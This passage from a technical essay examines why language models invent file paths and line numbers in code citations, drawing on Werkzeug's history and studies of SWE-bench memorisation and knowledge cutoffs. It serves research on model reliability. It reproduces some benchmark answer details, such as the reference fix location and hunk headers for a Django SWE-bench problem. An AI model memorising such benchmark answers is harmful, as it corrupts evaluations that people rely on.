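Models also invent names inside real libraries. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, ran code from six mostly older models and found that 8.1 to 40 per cent of responses used library features that don't exist. They counted four kinds of Python error: missing modules, failed imports, missing attributes (such as functions) and wrong types. An ordinary bug can also cause a wrong-type error, so the true rates may be lower. A missing module is the closest to an invented path, since importing `werkzeug.routing.validator` fails because `validator.py` doesn't exist.

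The findings on repetition probably apply to file paths too, so asking a model the same question again is a weak test of whether a path exists. Counting invented paths also raises the same problems as counting invented packages. For example, a checker that requires the `src/` in Werkzeug's paths makes the same kind of mistake as one that rejects `cv2`.

Package names and file paths differ most in how they become outdated. A registry is one global list from which names seldom disappear, while a file tree belongs to a single commit and can change with the next one. Spracklen and colleagues found that removed packages were a negligible source of error, but Werkzeug's `routing.py` disappeared in an ordinary update. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing from package studies about how common outdated file citations are. *PackMonitor* (2026) uses a complete list of packages to restrict a model's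 output to valid names, but the same method for paths would need the file tree of the right commit.

A guess is also more likely to match a real package than a real file. In July 2026, PyPI had about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million, so a plausible invented name may already be registered. Click, by comparison, has only 61 Python files. A path also has more parts to get right. In a hypothetical case, a model picks the right directory 95 per cent of the time and, when it does, picks the right file name 90 per cent of the time. It would get the whole path right about 86 per cent of the time.

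Finally, a model that writes code can often choose a package it knows well. Spracklen and colleagues found that models that recommended fewer distinct packages also invented fewer. A model asked where Werkzeug matches addresses has no such choice, because the user has already chosen the library and the feature. For these reasons, the 3.6 to 5.0 per cent in Churilov's study probably underestimates how often the same models would invent file paths, at least for files that people rarely mention. The rate could well be lower for a path as common as `flask/app.py`.

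## Why line numbers are harder to recall than paths

A traceback from a Flask application often lists `flask/app.py` several times, each with a different line number, and the numbers change between Flask versions. A model trained on thousands of these tracebacks encounters the same path repeatedly, but with many different line numbers. The model can't read the right number from the source code, because line numbers aren't part of a file's text. An editor generates them by counting line breaks.

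### Where models see line numbers

Line numbers get into training text mainly through links and the output of programming tools, which attach them to different things:

| Text | What the number refers to | What appears with it |
|---|---|---|
| Traceback | The line that failed or made a call | Path, function name, usually the text of the line |
| Hunk header | The first line of an excerpt around a change | Path, changed code, often the enclosing class or function |
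| Link to lines on GitHub | A line or range that a person selected | Repository, branch or commit, path, sometimes a discussion |
| Compiler message | The line that caused an error or warning | Path and message |
| Coverage report | Every line, or the lines that no test reached | Path, sometimes the whole file |

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces a typical traceback, in which one entry gives the path `tests/unittest_pyreverse_writer.py`, line number 32 and the import statement on that line. When an entry refers to a long method, the line number is usually somewhere in the middle of the method. For example, Werkzeug's `match` took up lines 1859–2047 of the old routing module, and a traceback through it would show 1859 or 2047 only if the error occurred on that line.

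A hunk header such as `@@ -39,6 +39,8 @@` describes an excerpt that starts at line 39 in both versions of the file and grows from six lines to eight with the change. Git normally includes three unchanged lines above the change, so the changed code starts slightly after line 39. The header often ends with the name of the enclosing class, which may start much earlier in the file.

GitHub links to specific lines are the closest thing to a code citation. A link ending in `#L1859-L2047` gives a full range, and the person who posted it may have explained what the code does. But if the link points to a branch rather than a commit, its line numbers can become wrong when the file changes. Software that converts web pages to plain text also often drops link addresses, including the line numbers in them.

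Compiler messages are mostly about the programmer's own files. Few people publish coverage reports that number every line of a library's source, like the one for Werkzeug's old routing module.

Some line numbers on web pages are misleading because many websites display code in boxes that number the lines from 1. In OpenAI's post, the Django method `authenticate` starts on line 5 of such a box, but it started on line 39 of the actual file. A model trained on the page's text may see the 5 next to the code.

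### Working out a number from memory

A model that had memorised a file's text, but had never seen the number it needed, could in principle calculate it. If $\ell_i$ is the length in lines of the $i$-th block of code in the file, including the comments and blank lines around it, then block $k$ starts on line

$$L_k = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \ell_i$$

A block's line number depends on everything above it in the file, but the file's path doesn't. To work out the line number of `match` from the text above it, a model would have to account for 1,858 lines, most of them unrelated to the user's question.

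Small errors in the estimated function lengths add up. Suppose, for example, that 40 functions come before the one the user wants, and the model's estimate of each length has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 lines. The errors partly cancel because some estimates are too long and others too short, but their variances still add up to 40 × 9 = 360, for a standard deviation of about 19 lines. If the total error is roughly normal, the model will be within five lines of the correct line number only about one time in five.

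Errors in the same direction don't cancel. If the model makes every function one line too short, perhaps because it forgets a blank line, it will be 40 lines off. This kind of error also grows faster with the length of the file:

| Functions above | Independent errors of 3 lines: standard deviation of the total | One line too short each time: total error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 40 | 19 | 40 |
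| 160 | 38 | 160 |

Consistent errors are plausible, because models make them even when the code is in the prompt. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models*, asked 13 models to find bugs in short student programs. A model sometimes identified the right line but gave a shifted line number. They suggest that it had skipped lines that don't affect the program's logic, such as comments, blank lines and lines that load libraries. The programs averaged only about 35 lines, and a library file has far more comments and blank lines to skip.

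A model that answers immediately probably doesn't calculate the line number, since it has to write the number within a few tokens. A reasoning model could try to write out the file and count the lines, but for `match` it would have to reproduce nearly two thousand lines without leaving any out. Otherwise, the model has to recall a number from its training data or guess one.

Line numbers are much harder to guess than paths. A model that knows the code does matching can narrow the candidates to names like `matcher.py`, but nothing about matching suggests line 1859. Training doesn't reward close guesses either, because the loss depends only on the probability of the correct token. When the text has 1859, the loss is no lower if the model expects 1860 than if it expects 12.

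### OpenAI's audit of remembered fixes

Models sometimes remember line numbers. The clearest published example comes from OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from SWE-bench. Each problem is based on a real bug report or feature request and has a reference fix, the diff that the project's programmers wrote. OpenAI suspected that models had seen these fixes in training, partly because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter "maybe" around version 4.1 or 4.2.

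OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem. GPT-5 had the problem's ID, the description, the reference fix and the tests. Over up to 15 turns, it could change its instructions and questions, and could write the first words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much specific information the answer contained beyond what GPT-5 had supplied, from "none" to "strong". For the strong cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the published examples, one for each model.

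GPT-5.2 received the ID of a Django problem, part of its description, and a request for its best guess at the fix. Its answer correctly included the path `django/contrib/auth/backends.py`, the method `ModelBackend.authenticate`, and an early return if the username or password is missing. But its hunk header was `@@ -1,6 +1,7 @@`, which would put the class on the first line of the file, while the real header is `@@ -39,6 +39,8 @@`.

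The header doesn't fit GPT-5.2's own diff either. It gives lengths of six and seven lines, but the code below it has 12 lines before the change and 14 after. The wrong lengths may not be a failure of memory. *Diff-XYZ* (Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2025) points out that a header is hard to write because it comes before the hunk, so the model has to state the length of text it hasn't written yet. The starting line of 1 looks like a placeholder. GPT-5.2 called the diff approximate and wrote rows of X's and Y's where the file hashes belong.

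GPT-5.2 got the location and the idea of the fix right, but it got some of the code wrong and gave no usable line number. It put the new check before the code that looks for the username under another name, whereas the real fix puts it after, so the model's version would reject some valid logins. OpenAI is therefore too generous in describing this answer as the exact reference fix.

Gemini 3 Flash did much better on another Django problem. GPT-5 gave it only the problem's ID and asked for the complete fix, including the hunk headers. Gemini gave the line numbers in both headers exactly, `@@ -7,7 +7,7 @@` and `@@ -17,7 +17,7 @@`. It seems to have remembered these numbers rather than counted the lines it wrote. Each real hunk starts with a blank line, which Gemini left out, so its own hunks are six lines long in both the old and new versions, but its headers still give the length as seven.

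This case was favourable because both changes were near the top of the file and the prompt asked for a specific diff. The audit doesn't show whether Gemini would give the right lines if a user asked where Django validates usernames. The diff doesn't directly give the line where the class `ASCIIUsernameValidator` starts, which is line 9, so the model would have to work it out from the header.

Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and method for a fix in the astronomy library Astropy, and quoted a comment and the code below it word for word. The code was on lines 1242–1247 of a long file, but GPT-5 hadn't asked Claude for line numbers, so the example doesn't show whether Claude could recall them.

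The audit can't show how often models remember line numbers. GPT-5 had the answers and could keep trying, and OpenAI published three of the strongest results without saying how many problems received each rating. The examples show only that a model can store a path without the line number and can sometimes store both.

### Counting lines with the file in view

Tests that include the file in the model's prompt show how much of the difficulty comes from counting lines, because poor memory can't explain a wrong line number in those tests.

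Models count the items in short lists well but are less good at finding the item at a given position. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of up to 20 letters or words. The 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 always counted the items correctly. When asked for the item at a given position in a list of 20, it was right 84 per cent of the time if the position was counted from the start and 16 per cent if it was counted from the end. Even Claude Opus 4.6 usually failed to identify the second-to-last line of a two-line program. Line numbers are counted from the start, the easier direction, but library files are much longer than 20 lines.

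Language models lose count in longer texts. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models how many identical items a sequence contained. In half of the measurements, the model lost count by the time the sequence reached about 50 items, and the best model counted up to 627. Letting models reason first did not change the median. Past their limits, models often gave round numbers or were off by exactly 100. The range that Code Llama invented in Arafat's study, 800–850, also starts and ends on round numbers, but one example is weak evidence.

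Lines of code should be easier to count than identical items. They differ from one another, so a reasoning model can write a number beside each one as it goes, which doesn't work for identical items. But this takes a lot of text for a long file, and a tool can do it instantly. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) describes a test in which agents had to fetch particular lines from a text file too long for them to count reliably. They could pass by calling a tool that reads a given range, as long as they didn't try to estimate the position themselves.

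Printing a number beside each line removes the need to count. Xu and colleagues did this to avoid the displaced answers, but they don't report how much it helped. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on code editing in *To Diff or Not to Diff?* They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 2024 model, to write its changes in several formats, some of which identified the place to edit by line number and others by quoting the existing code. The table shows the average percentage of edits that passed the tests.

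| How the model wrote its changes | Code without line numbers (%) | Code with line numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| By line number, changed lines only | 14.1 | 31.1 |
| By line number, with three lines of context | 33.2 | 37.7 |
| By quoting the shortest unique passage | 45.7 | not tested |
| By quoting at least three lines of context | 54.4 | not tested |
| By rewriting all the code | 57.1 | not tested |

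Showing line numbers in the margin more than doubled the score for the most compact format, so miscounting must have caused many of its errors. But both numbered versions still did worse than the formats that quote code. A diff header also requires line counts and a starting line in the new version of the file, which the margin numbers don't supply directly.

Models can do worse with one diff format than another for reasons other than wrong line numbers. Glukhov and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 produced a correct edit 95 per cent of the time when it quoted the text to replace and 81 per cent of the time when it wrote a standard diff. But the scoring used the line numbers in hunk headers only to choose between several possible places for an edit, which was necessary in less than 1 per cent of cases, so wrong line numbers can't explain most of the gap. Leaving the numbers out of the headers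 lowered the standard diff score to 69 per cent.

Some models make mistakes even when they only have to copy a line number from the margin. In *CTE-Bench*, Zhang (2026) showed three models two numbered versions of a program and asked which line had changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the exact line 55 per cent of the time and was within one line 91 per cent of the time. DeepSeek V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5 each gave the exact line about 7 per cent of the time and were within one line less than 20 per cent of the time. This was a side test with only 49 different edits, and in an early version a blank line at the top of the code had shifted the numbering by one. Zhang corrected that, but most of Sonnet's remaining errors are also off by one, so the figures need independent confirmation.

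Other researchers report similar trouble without detailed figures. *Explainable Fault Localization for Programming Assignments via LLM-Guided Annotation* (2025) found that models often did poorly when asked for the line numbers of bugs, even when the code had line numbers. The researchers instead had the model copy out the program and mark the faulty lines, then used ordinary software to match those lines to the original. In *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025), between 90 and 93 per cent of answers gave a valid line, whether or not the input had line numbers. A valid line was not necessarily the correct one, so this measure would miss a misplaced range.

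*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Microsoft's CodeAI and VS Code teams, 2026) describes a model that is given numbered code and must start each suggested edit with a line number and the current text of that line. To insert something new, the model has to delete an existing line and rewrite it with the addition. In preliminary experiments, this format reduced off-by-one errors. It also makes errors detectable, because software can check whether the quoted text is on that line.

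In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, the security researcher Can Bölük, writing as _can1357 (2026), gave each line a short code computed from its content, and the model had to copy this code along with the line number. For most of the 16 models tested, this worked at least as well as quoting the old text.

When models are given numbered code, their errors are often a single line, while Arafat found GPT-4's closed-book ranges off by 50 to 200 lines. Copying slips can't explain errors that large, but miscounting a long file from memory could, and so could remembering an outdated number. To separate these causes, researchers could ask the same questions without the file, with the plain file and with a numbered copy. If a model does well with the plain file but badly without it, it has trouble recalling the file. If it improves only when the numbers are visible, it can't count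 lines reliably, so even a perfect memory of the code wouldn't give it the right range.

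## What happens when the library has changed since training

A model with a perfect memory of a library's code can still give a wrong citation, because the maintainers may have changed the code since the model was trained. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Developers usually publish one cutoff for the whole model, but its knowledge of a particular library may be older than that date. For example, a model with a cutoff in 2026 may still give a function's location as it was in 2021.

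### Stated and effective cutoffs

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the cutoff a developer reports from the effective cutoff, the date of the version of a source that best matches the model's knowledge. A model can have a different effective cutoff for each source it learned from.

They estimated effective cutoffs by measuring perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a text. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$,

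$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

A model's perplexity on a text is lower when it gives the text's tokens higher probabilities. Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured the perplexity of the first 512 tokens of every version, left out the most extreme values and averaged the rest for each month. They took the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff.

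For Pythia, an open model, this was March 2020, the date of the copy of Wikipedia in its training data. For RedPajama, it was the middle of 2019, even though its training data included a copy of Wikipedia from 2023. The difference comes from the rest of RedPajama's training data, most of which came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A crawl made in 2023 includes many pages that nobody has updated for years. More than 80 per cent of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's training data was from before 2023.

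Removing duplicates did not solve the problem, because the software missed many copies that differed only slightly, for example in their spacing. Removing them can even make the problem worse. Pythia's developers deliberately included their copy of Wikipedia three times in the training data. When they trained another version on data without duplicates, its effective cutoff moved earlier, because older copies from the web now made up more of the Wikipedia text.

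For *New York Times* articles, which rarely change after publication, the effective cutoffs matched the reported ones. So the mismatch mainly affects texts that people keep revising, such as source code. Cheng and colleagues didn't test code, and the models they tested are several years old. Developers may have since reduced the mismatch by cleaning their data better, but the conditions that caused it also exist for software libraries.

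### Old copies of the same file

Werkzeug's old routing module is still online in many places outside its own repository. One programmer copied the whole library into another project, so their site has the file under the path `bundled/werkzeug/werkzeug/routing.py` (Werkzeug, 2010). A copy of calibre-web, a program for browsing e-book collections, contains two versions of the file, one with 1,636 lines (Werkzeug, 2013) and one with 1,775 (Werkzeug, 2014). The documentation site for a different library, Coaster, has a web page of the old module, Pallets' *Source code for werkzeug.routing*. Tutorials, forum answers and tracebacks from before the change still give the old path.

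A later cutoff adds newer text to the training data but doesn't remove the older text. Suppose programmers had mentioned the location of Werkzeug's routing code equally often every year since 2007, the year in the file's copyright notice. By the middle of 2026, the old path would have 15 years of mentions and the new ones four, so the new paths would make up about a fifth of the total. The real share could be higher, since old web pages disappear and model developers can give recent data more weight.

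A model that has learned several versions of a library could still give the right answer if it distinguished between them. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 328 Python problems about 26 libraries. Each problem requires code that works with a specified version of a library, and the correct code depends on a change the developers made between versions. One problem requires a type of chart in version 0.13.0 of the plotting library Seaborn. GPT-4o-mini used the argument `bw`, which that version had replaced with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

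The library versions date from 2014 to 2023, so most of the models had probably seen them in training. Even so, the largest commercial models, including o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved only 48 to 51 per cent of the problems. Some failures may have been ordinary bugs, because Misra and colleagues counted any code that failed the tests, whatever the reason. Models usually did much better when they received the error message from a failed test and tried again, with GPT-4.1 rising from 49 to 63 per cent. This doesn't prove that they already knew the right version, because an error message can contain the answer, as the one for `bw` does by naming both new arguments.

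These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably score higher. But the test prompts always gave the library version, and people who ask where Werkzeug matches a request often don't. A model that has learned both layouts may then describe the one the user doesn't have installed. Naming the version in the question at least removes that ambiguity.

### How Werkzeug's routing file became a directory

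Pallets announced the new router in the release notes for version 2.2.0 of 23 July 2022 but didn't mention that `routing.py` had become a directory. The notes for the next two releases contain only indirect evidence of the change. Version 2.2.1, released four days later, made `ValidationError` importable from `werkzeug.routing` again, which suggests that the move had broken that import. Version 2.2.2, released on 8 August, cleaned up the "subpackage imports in `werkzeug.routing`". A model could therefore memorize the release notes without learning where the code had moved.

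The model wouldn't have learned the new file paths from most programs that use Werkzeug either, because `from werkzeug.routing import Map` works both before and after the change. To learn them, a model needs source files, tracebacks or diffs from after July 2022.

The line numbers in this table come from the coverage report on the old `routing.py` and the one on `routing/__init__.py`, which dates from June 2023.

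| Citation | Version 2.1 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| `werkzeug/routing.py`, lines 1859–2047 (`MapAdapter.match`) | Correct | No such file |
| `werkzeug/routing.py`, lines 903–971 (`Rule.match`, which compared one rule with the address) | Correct | No such file |
| `werkzeug/routing/map.py` (`MapAdapter.match`) | No such file | Correct |
| `werkzeug/routing/matcher.py` (`StateMachineMatcher`) | No such file | Correct |
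| `werkzeug/routing.py`, lines 96–101 (what happens when no rule matches) | Correct | Right lines, wrong file |
| `werkzeug/routing/validator.py` | No such file | No such file |

The third and fourth rows show that a citation can also be too new. A developer whose application still runs on version 2.1 won't find `map.py` or `matcher.py`, although both are correct for the current release.

The citation in the fifth row has an outdated path, but its line numbers are still correct. The old module began with 107 lines of explanation, which the maintainers moved unchanged to the top of `routing/__init__.py`.

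### Edits that move code further down

Usually the path stays valid and the line numbers become wrong. If a commit adds lines near the top of a file, everything below moves down, including functions that nobody has touched. Suppose that, since the version a model remembers, the maintainers have made $n$ edits above a certain line, and that edit $j$ added $a_j$ lines and removed $d_j$. The new line number is

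$$L_{\text{new}} = L_{\text{old}} + \sum_{j=1}^{n}(a_j - d_j)$$

The hunk header `@@ -39,6 +39,8 @@`, for example, describes an edit that moves all the code below it down by two lines.

Even a change to the documentation can shift line numbers. Lines 669–673 of the old `routing.py` contain a note about how version 2.1 treats a special character in web addresses, and a blank line. When the maintainers added these lines, they moved `MapAdapter.match` down by five lines, although that method starts more than a thousand lines later. Any line number cited for the method before that edit was then off by five, unless another edit compensated.

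These shifts can be large. The 2014 copy of `routing.py` in calibre-web is 139 lines longer than the 2013 copy, so code near the end of the file may have moved by more than a hundred lines. By version 2.1, `MapAdapter.match` started on line 1859, which is past the end of both copies.

Shifts of this size could explain the errors Arafat found in GPT-4's line ranges, but so could miscounting. The file's history can sometimes show which caused them.

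### Checking whether a citation was ever right

Git, the program that manages most repositories, keeps every recorded version of a file, including files that the maintainers have since deleted. The following command searches a copy of Werkzeug's repository for every commit that touched a given path:

`git log --all --full-history -- '*routing/validator.py'`

The asterisk makes the search match paths with or without a leading `src/`. If the command finds nothing, the file was never in that repository, so the model can't have learned the path from an old version. If it finds a file that the maintainers later moved or deleted, the citation may be out of date.

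Line ranges take more work to check, because the checker has to find the function's first and last lines in each version from before the model's cutoff and compare them with the cited range. An exact match suggests that the citation is out of date, while a range that matches no version suggests that the model miscounted or guessed.

A loose standard makes accidental matches likely. Suppose a function has started on 30 different lines in a file of 2,000 lines. A random line number would exactly match one of them 1.5 per cent of the time. If the checker also accepts numbers up to ten lines away, each starting line covers 21 numbers, and a random guess could succeed about 30 per cent of the time. The checker should require a close match, preferably at both ends of the range, or look for a pattern across many citations. If a model's ranges for one library all fit the same old release, chance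 is an unlikely explanation.

The same check is worth making when a line range lies past the end of the file, as Code Llama's did, because the file may once have been longer.

GPT-4's citation of `werkzeug/routing/validator.py` fails the history test, since no version of Werkzeug had such a file. The `werkzeug/routing/` directory has existed only since version 2.2.0, which counts against Arafat's explanation that the training data was outdated. If GPT-4 had been trained only on older versions, the natural answer would have been `werkzeug/routing.py`, which was correct for many years.

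A weaker form of Arafat's explanation is still possible. That version of GPT-4 came out in November 2023, 16 months after the change, so its training data may have included some text about the new directory but too little for it to learn the file names. In that case, newer data could have prevented the error, even though the path never existed.

The word itself may also have come from the old module. That module defines a class called `ValidationError`, and its documentation for the class `UnicodeConverter` includes the sentence "This is the default validator." GPT-4 may have combined a word from the old file with the new directory, or it may have followed common naming habits. The history test can't distinguish between these possibilities because it shows only whether the path ever existed.

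The test also covers only one repository. A path that never existed in Werkzeug may exist in a fork or in another library, and the model may have attributed it to the wrong project. That would also be a memory error, but retraining on the latest version of Werkzeug might not correct it.

### Questions from after the cutoff

Researchers can also look for the effect of a training cutoff by comparing a model's answers to older and newer questions. Alebachew and colleagues did this with the 482 Stack Overflow questions they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the two models from 2024. The questions come from StackRepoQA, their collection of 1,318 questions about 134 Java projects. Language models scored each answer from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the accepted one.

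The reported accuracy of about 58 per cent for answers without retrieval is probably not the share of correct answers. It is close to 5.88, the average score Claude gave its own answers. Likewise, the 64 per cent reported for the best form of retrieval is close to the 6.45 Claude gave its own answers with that retrieval. GPT-4o gave Claude's answers without retrieval a higher average score of 7.21.

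Both models did worse on questions that people had posted after the cutoff:

| Model | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no retrieval | 6.59 | 5.44 | 1.15 |
| GPT-4o, no retrieval | 6.97 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with retrieval | 7.00 | 5.68 | 1.32 |

The differences without retrieval are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0009 for Claude and p = 0.0024 for GPT-4o). The true difference for GPT-4o may be even larger. Alebachew and colleagues set its cutoff at 1 June 2024, but they used a version that OpenAI released in May, so the real cutoff must have been earlier and some questions in the "before" group were new to the model.

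Alebachew and colleagues conclude that the models often did well on older questions because they had memorised the answers. Some responses matched the accepted answer almost word for word. One about WireMock, a tool for simulating web services, repeated the distinctive phrase "Stateful Behaviour", which is fairly strong evidence of memorisation. A response about the database library Ebean is weaker evidence. It recommended replacing `int` with `Integer`, as the accepted answer did, but a model could work out such a short fix for itself. The paper gives only a handful of examples and doesn't report how many of the high scores came from copied answers.

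They also told Claude to ignore what it knew and use only the code that the retrieval system found. It then averaged 6.11, below the 6.54 it had scored from memory on the same kind of question. They take this as further evidence of memorisation. But the 6.54 is an average from two judges, while the test with retrieval had only one. The judges differed by more than a point on Claude's answers, so the comparison could come out either way depending on which judge they used.

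The last row of the table suggests that outdated knowledge of the code wasn't the main problem. If it had been, giving Claude the current code should have helped most with the newer questions. But retrieval raised the score by 0.41 points for older questions and by only 0.24 for newer ones. Perhaps the newer questions were harder, or the retrieval system often failed to find the right code. Claude may also have no longer been able to rely on memorised answers, and the code may have been a poor substitute.

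The date of a question is also a poor guide to the age of the code. Someone can ask in 2025 about a class that hasn't changed since 2015, and the model may know that class well. To measure how much outdated knowledge affects citations, researchers would have to sort the questions by when the code last moved. They could ask about functions that moved shortly before the cutoff, functions that moved shortly after it, and functions that hadn't moved for many years, and then run the history test on the wrong answers.

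Memorised answers can also lead to wrong citations. An accepted answer from 2015 may still explain correctly how a feature works, so a model that repeats it can get a high score. But any file path and line numbers in that answer also date from 2015 and may not match the current code.

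## When a model does remember the repository

A bug report usually describes what went wrong without saying which file contains the faulty code. Several research teams have given models only the report and asked them to name the file. The models were often right on the best-known Python projects. The teams mainly wanted to find out whether models had memorised the problems in SWE-bench, but their experiments are also closed-book tests of file paths, with far more questions than Arafat's 30.

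### Naming the file from a bug report

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) tested ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each prompt contained a repository's name and the text of a GitHub issue (a bug report or feature request). The model had to reason about the problem and then give the path of a single file. An answer was correct if it exactly matched the path of a file that programmers changed in the real fix.

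Liang and colleagues took 500 issues from SWE-bench Verified, which covers 12 Python repositories, and 200 from the rest of SWE-bench. They added 217 newer issues from the same repositories, 245 issues from seven popular Python projects outside the benchmark (including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch), and 75 issues from C# repositories. In the table, the first number is the percentage of correct answers for all issues, and the number in brackets is the percentage for issues that contain no file path or import statement.

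| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Rest of SWE-bench | Newer issues, same repositories | Seven other projects | C# repositories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 (50) | 59 (51) | 44 (31) | 47 (32) | 20 (6) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68 (59) | 65 (59) | 46 (35) | 53 (40) | 25 (12) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 71 (63) | 67 (61) | 55 (45) | 53 (39) | 30 (18) |
| Claude 4 Opus | 73 (66) | 71 (65) | 56 (47) | 56 (42) | 36 (25) |
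| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 62 (51) | 66 (58) | 47 (35) | 50 (38) | 21 (7) |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 62 (52) | 59 (52) | 48 (36) | 47 (34) | 22 (9) |
| GPT-4.1 | 63 (56) | 57 (50) | 43 (32) | 47 (35) | 24 (10) |
| o3-mini | 68 (60) | 61 (54) | 52 (40) | 46 (31) | 21 (7) |
| o4-mini | 67 (58) | 61 (55) | 50 (39) | 50 (36) | 22 (9) |
| o3 | 76 (70) | 69 (63) | 59 (50) | 55 (47) | 30 (18) |
| Average | 67 (59) | 64 (57) | 50 (39) | 50 (37) | 25 (12) |

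The best result was o3's 76 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. In their text, Liang and colleagues put the highest score on the seven other projects at 53 per cent, but their chart, which the table follows, shows 55 for o3 and 56 for Claude 4 Opus. For the newer issues, the text gives 50–68 per cent and the chart shows 43–59.

About 27 per cent of the issues in SWE-bench Verified contained a path or an import statement, which practically gives away the answer, and the two sets of scores imply that o3 was right on about nine in ten of these. In C#, such hints account for most of the weaker models' correct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 20 per cent amounts to 15 correct answers, with about 11 on the 11 issues that had a hint and only about four on the other 64. The C# repositories were about as large as the Python ones, averaging 717 files compared with 764, so their size doesn't explain the low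 scores. The models had probably seen much less of these projects in training.

### Old issues and new ones

Liang and colleagues conclude that models have memorised individual benchmark problems and that they know the 12 SWE-bench repositories better than other popular projects. The results support the first conclusion more than the second. The largest drop in Python, 17 points on average, is between SWE-bench Verified and newer issues in the same repositories. The models did no better on those newer issues than on issues from the seven other projects. That comparison is rough, because Liang and colleagues don't give the ages of the other projects' issues, and some of those projects, such as PyTorch, are much bigger.

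Memory of individual problems could explain the drop. GitHub has displayed the older issues for years, with links to pull requests that list the changed files, so a model could have learned which file goes with which issue without seeing the benchmark. Publicity for the benchmark is unlikely to be the main cause, because the models scored only three or four points lower on the rest of SWE-bench than on the Verified subset, which gets far more attention.

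Outdated paths could also account for part of the drop, since the maintainers may have moved files before the newer issues appeared. The models may also have seen some of the newer issues in training, because Liang and colleagues chose them mostly from after SWE-bench's cutoff date, and the models' training data continued past that date.

In another test, they removed functions from files and asked eight of the models to rewrite them. When Claude 4 Opus did this for SWE-bench Verified, 35 per cent of its five-token sequences matched the fixed version of the function, compared with 18 per cent for newer issues and 14 per cent for the other projects. This suggests that the model remembers the code, but it doesn't prove that the model learned from the benchmark, because a fix also becomes part of the project's code. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) found 79 per cent of the fixes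 from SWE-bench Verified in The Stack v2, an ordinary collection of public code.

### Adding a list of file names

A model may fail to name the right file because it doesn't understand the bug or because it doesn't know the file names. In *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) helped to separate these causes by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each issue twice, once on its own and once with a list of the repository's file paths. The models never saw any code.

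Prathifkumar and colleagues tested the models on issues from SWE-bench Verified, BeetleBox and SWE-rebench. They took 100 issues from each of five BeetleBox projects, including Ansible and Apache Airflow. From SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding recent problems, they took 109 issues from January 2025 and 50 from September 2025. Both months are after the November 2024 cutoff they give for the models. The table shows how often a model named at least one of the right files.

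| Issues | Claude 3.5, issue only (%) | Claude 3.5, with file list (%) | Claude 3.7, issue only (%) | Claude 3.7, with file list (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 72.8 | 83.6 | 71.0 | 82.4 |
| BeetleBox | 43.0 | 68.6 | 44.6 | 59.8 |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 34.9 | 87.2 | 38.5 | 81.7 |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 34.0 | 74.0 | 30.0 | 70.0 |

With the list, the models did as well on the January 2025 issues as on SWE-bench Verified. So those issues weren't harder to understand, and the models had mostly lacked the file names. On SWE-bench Verified, the list added only about 11 points, which means the models already knew most of the names they needed or remembered the answers themselves. The experiment can't show which, because the sets of issues differ in both age and project.

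Prathifkumar and colleagues favour the explanation that models have memorised the answers. They argue that the task should be "logically impossible" with so little information, but that is too strong, because a programmer who works on Django could often name the right file from a bug report, especially one that mentions a class or function.

They also report that the models were almost six times better on SWE-bench Verified than on BeetleBox at finding every file in a fix (65 per cent compared with 12 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Part of that gap probably arises because fixes in the other sets seem to change several files more often. Fattha, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization*, calculated that only 14 per cent of the fixes in SWE-bench Verified change more than one file. With the file list, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found at least one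 right file for 87 per cent of the January issues but every right file for only 43 per cent. On SWE-bench Verified, the figures were much closer, at 84 and 76 per cent.

The scoring also ignored wrong files in an answer, so a model could raise its score by listing more files. Prathifkumar and colleagues don't report how many files the models listed.

### Disguising the repository

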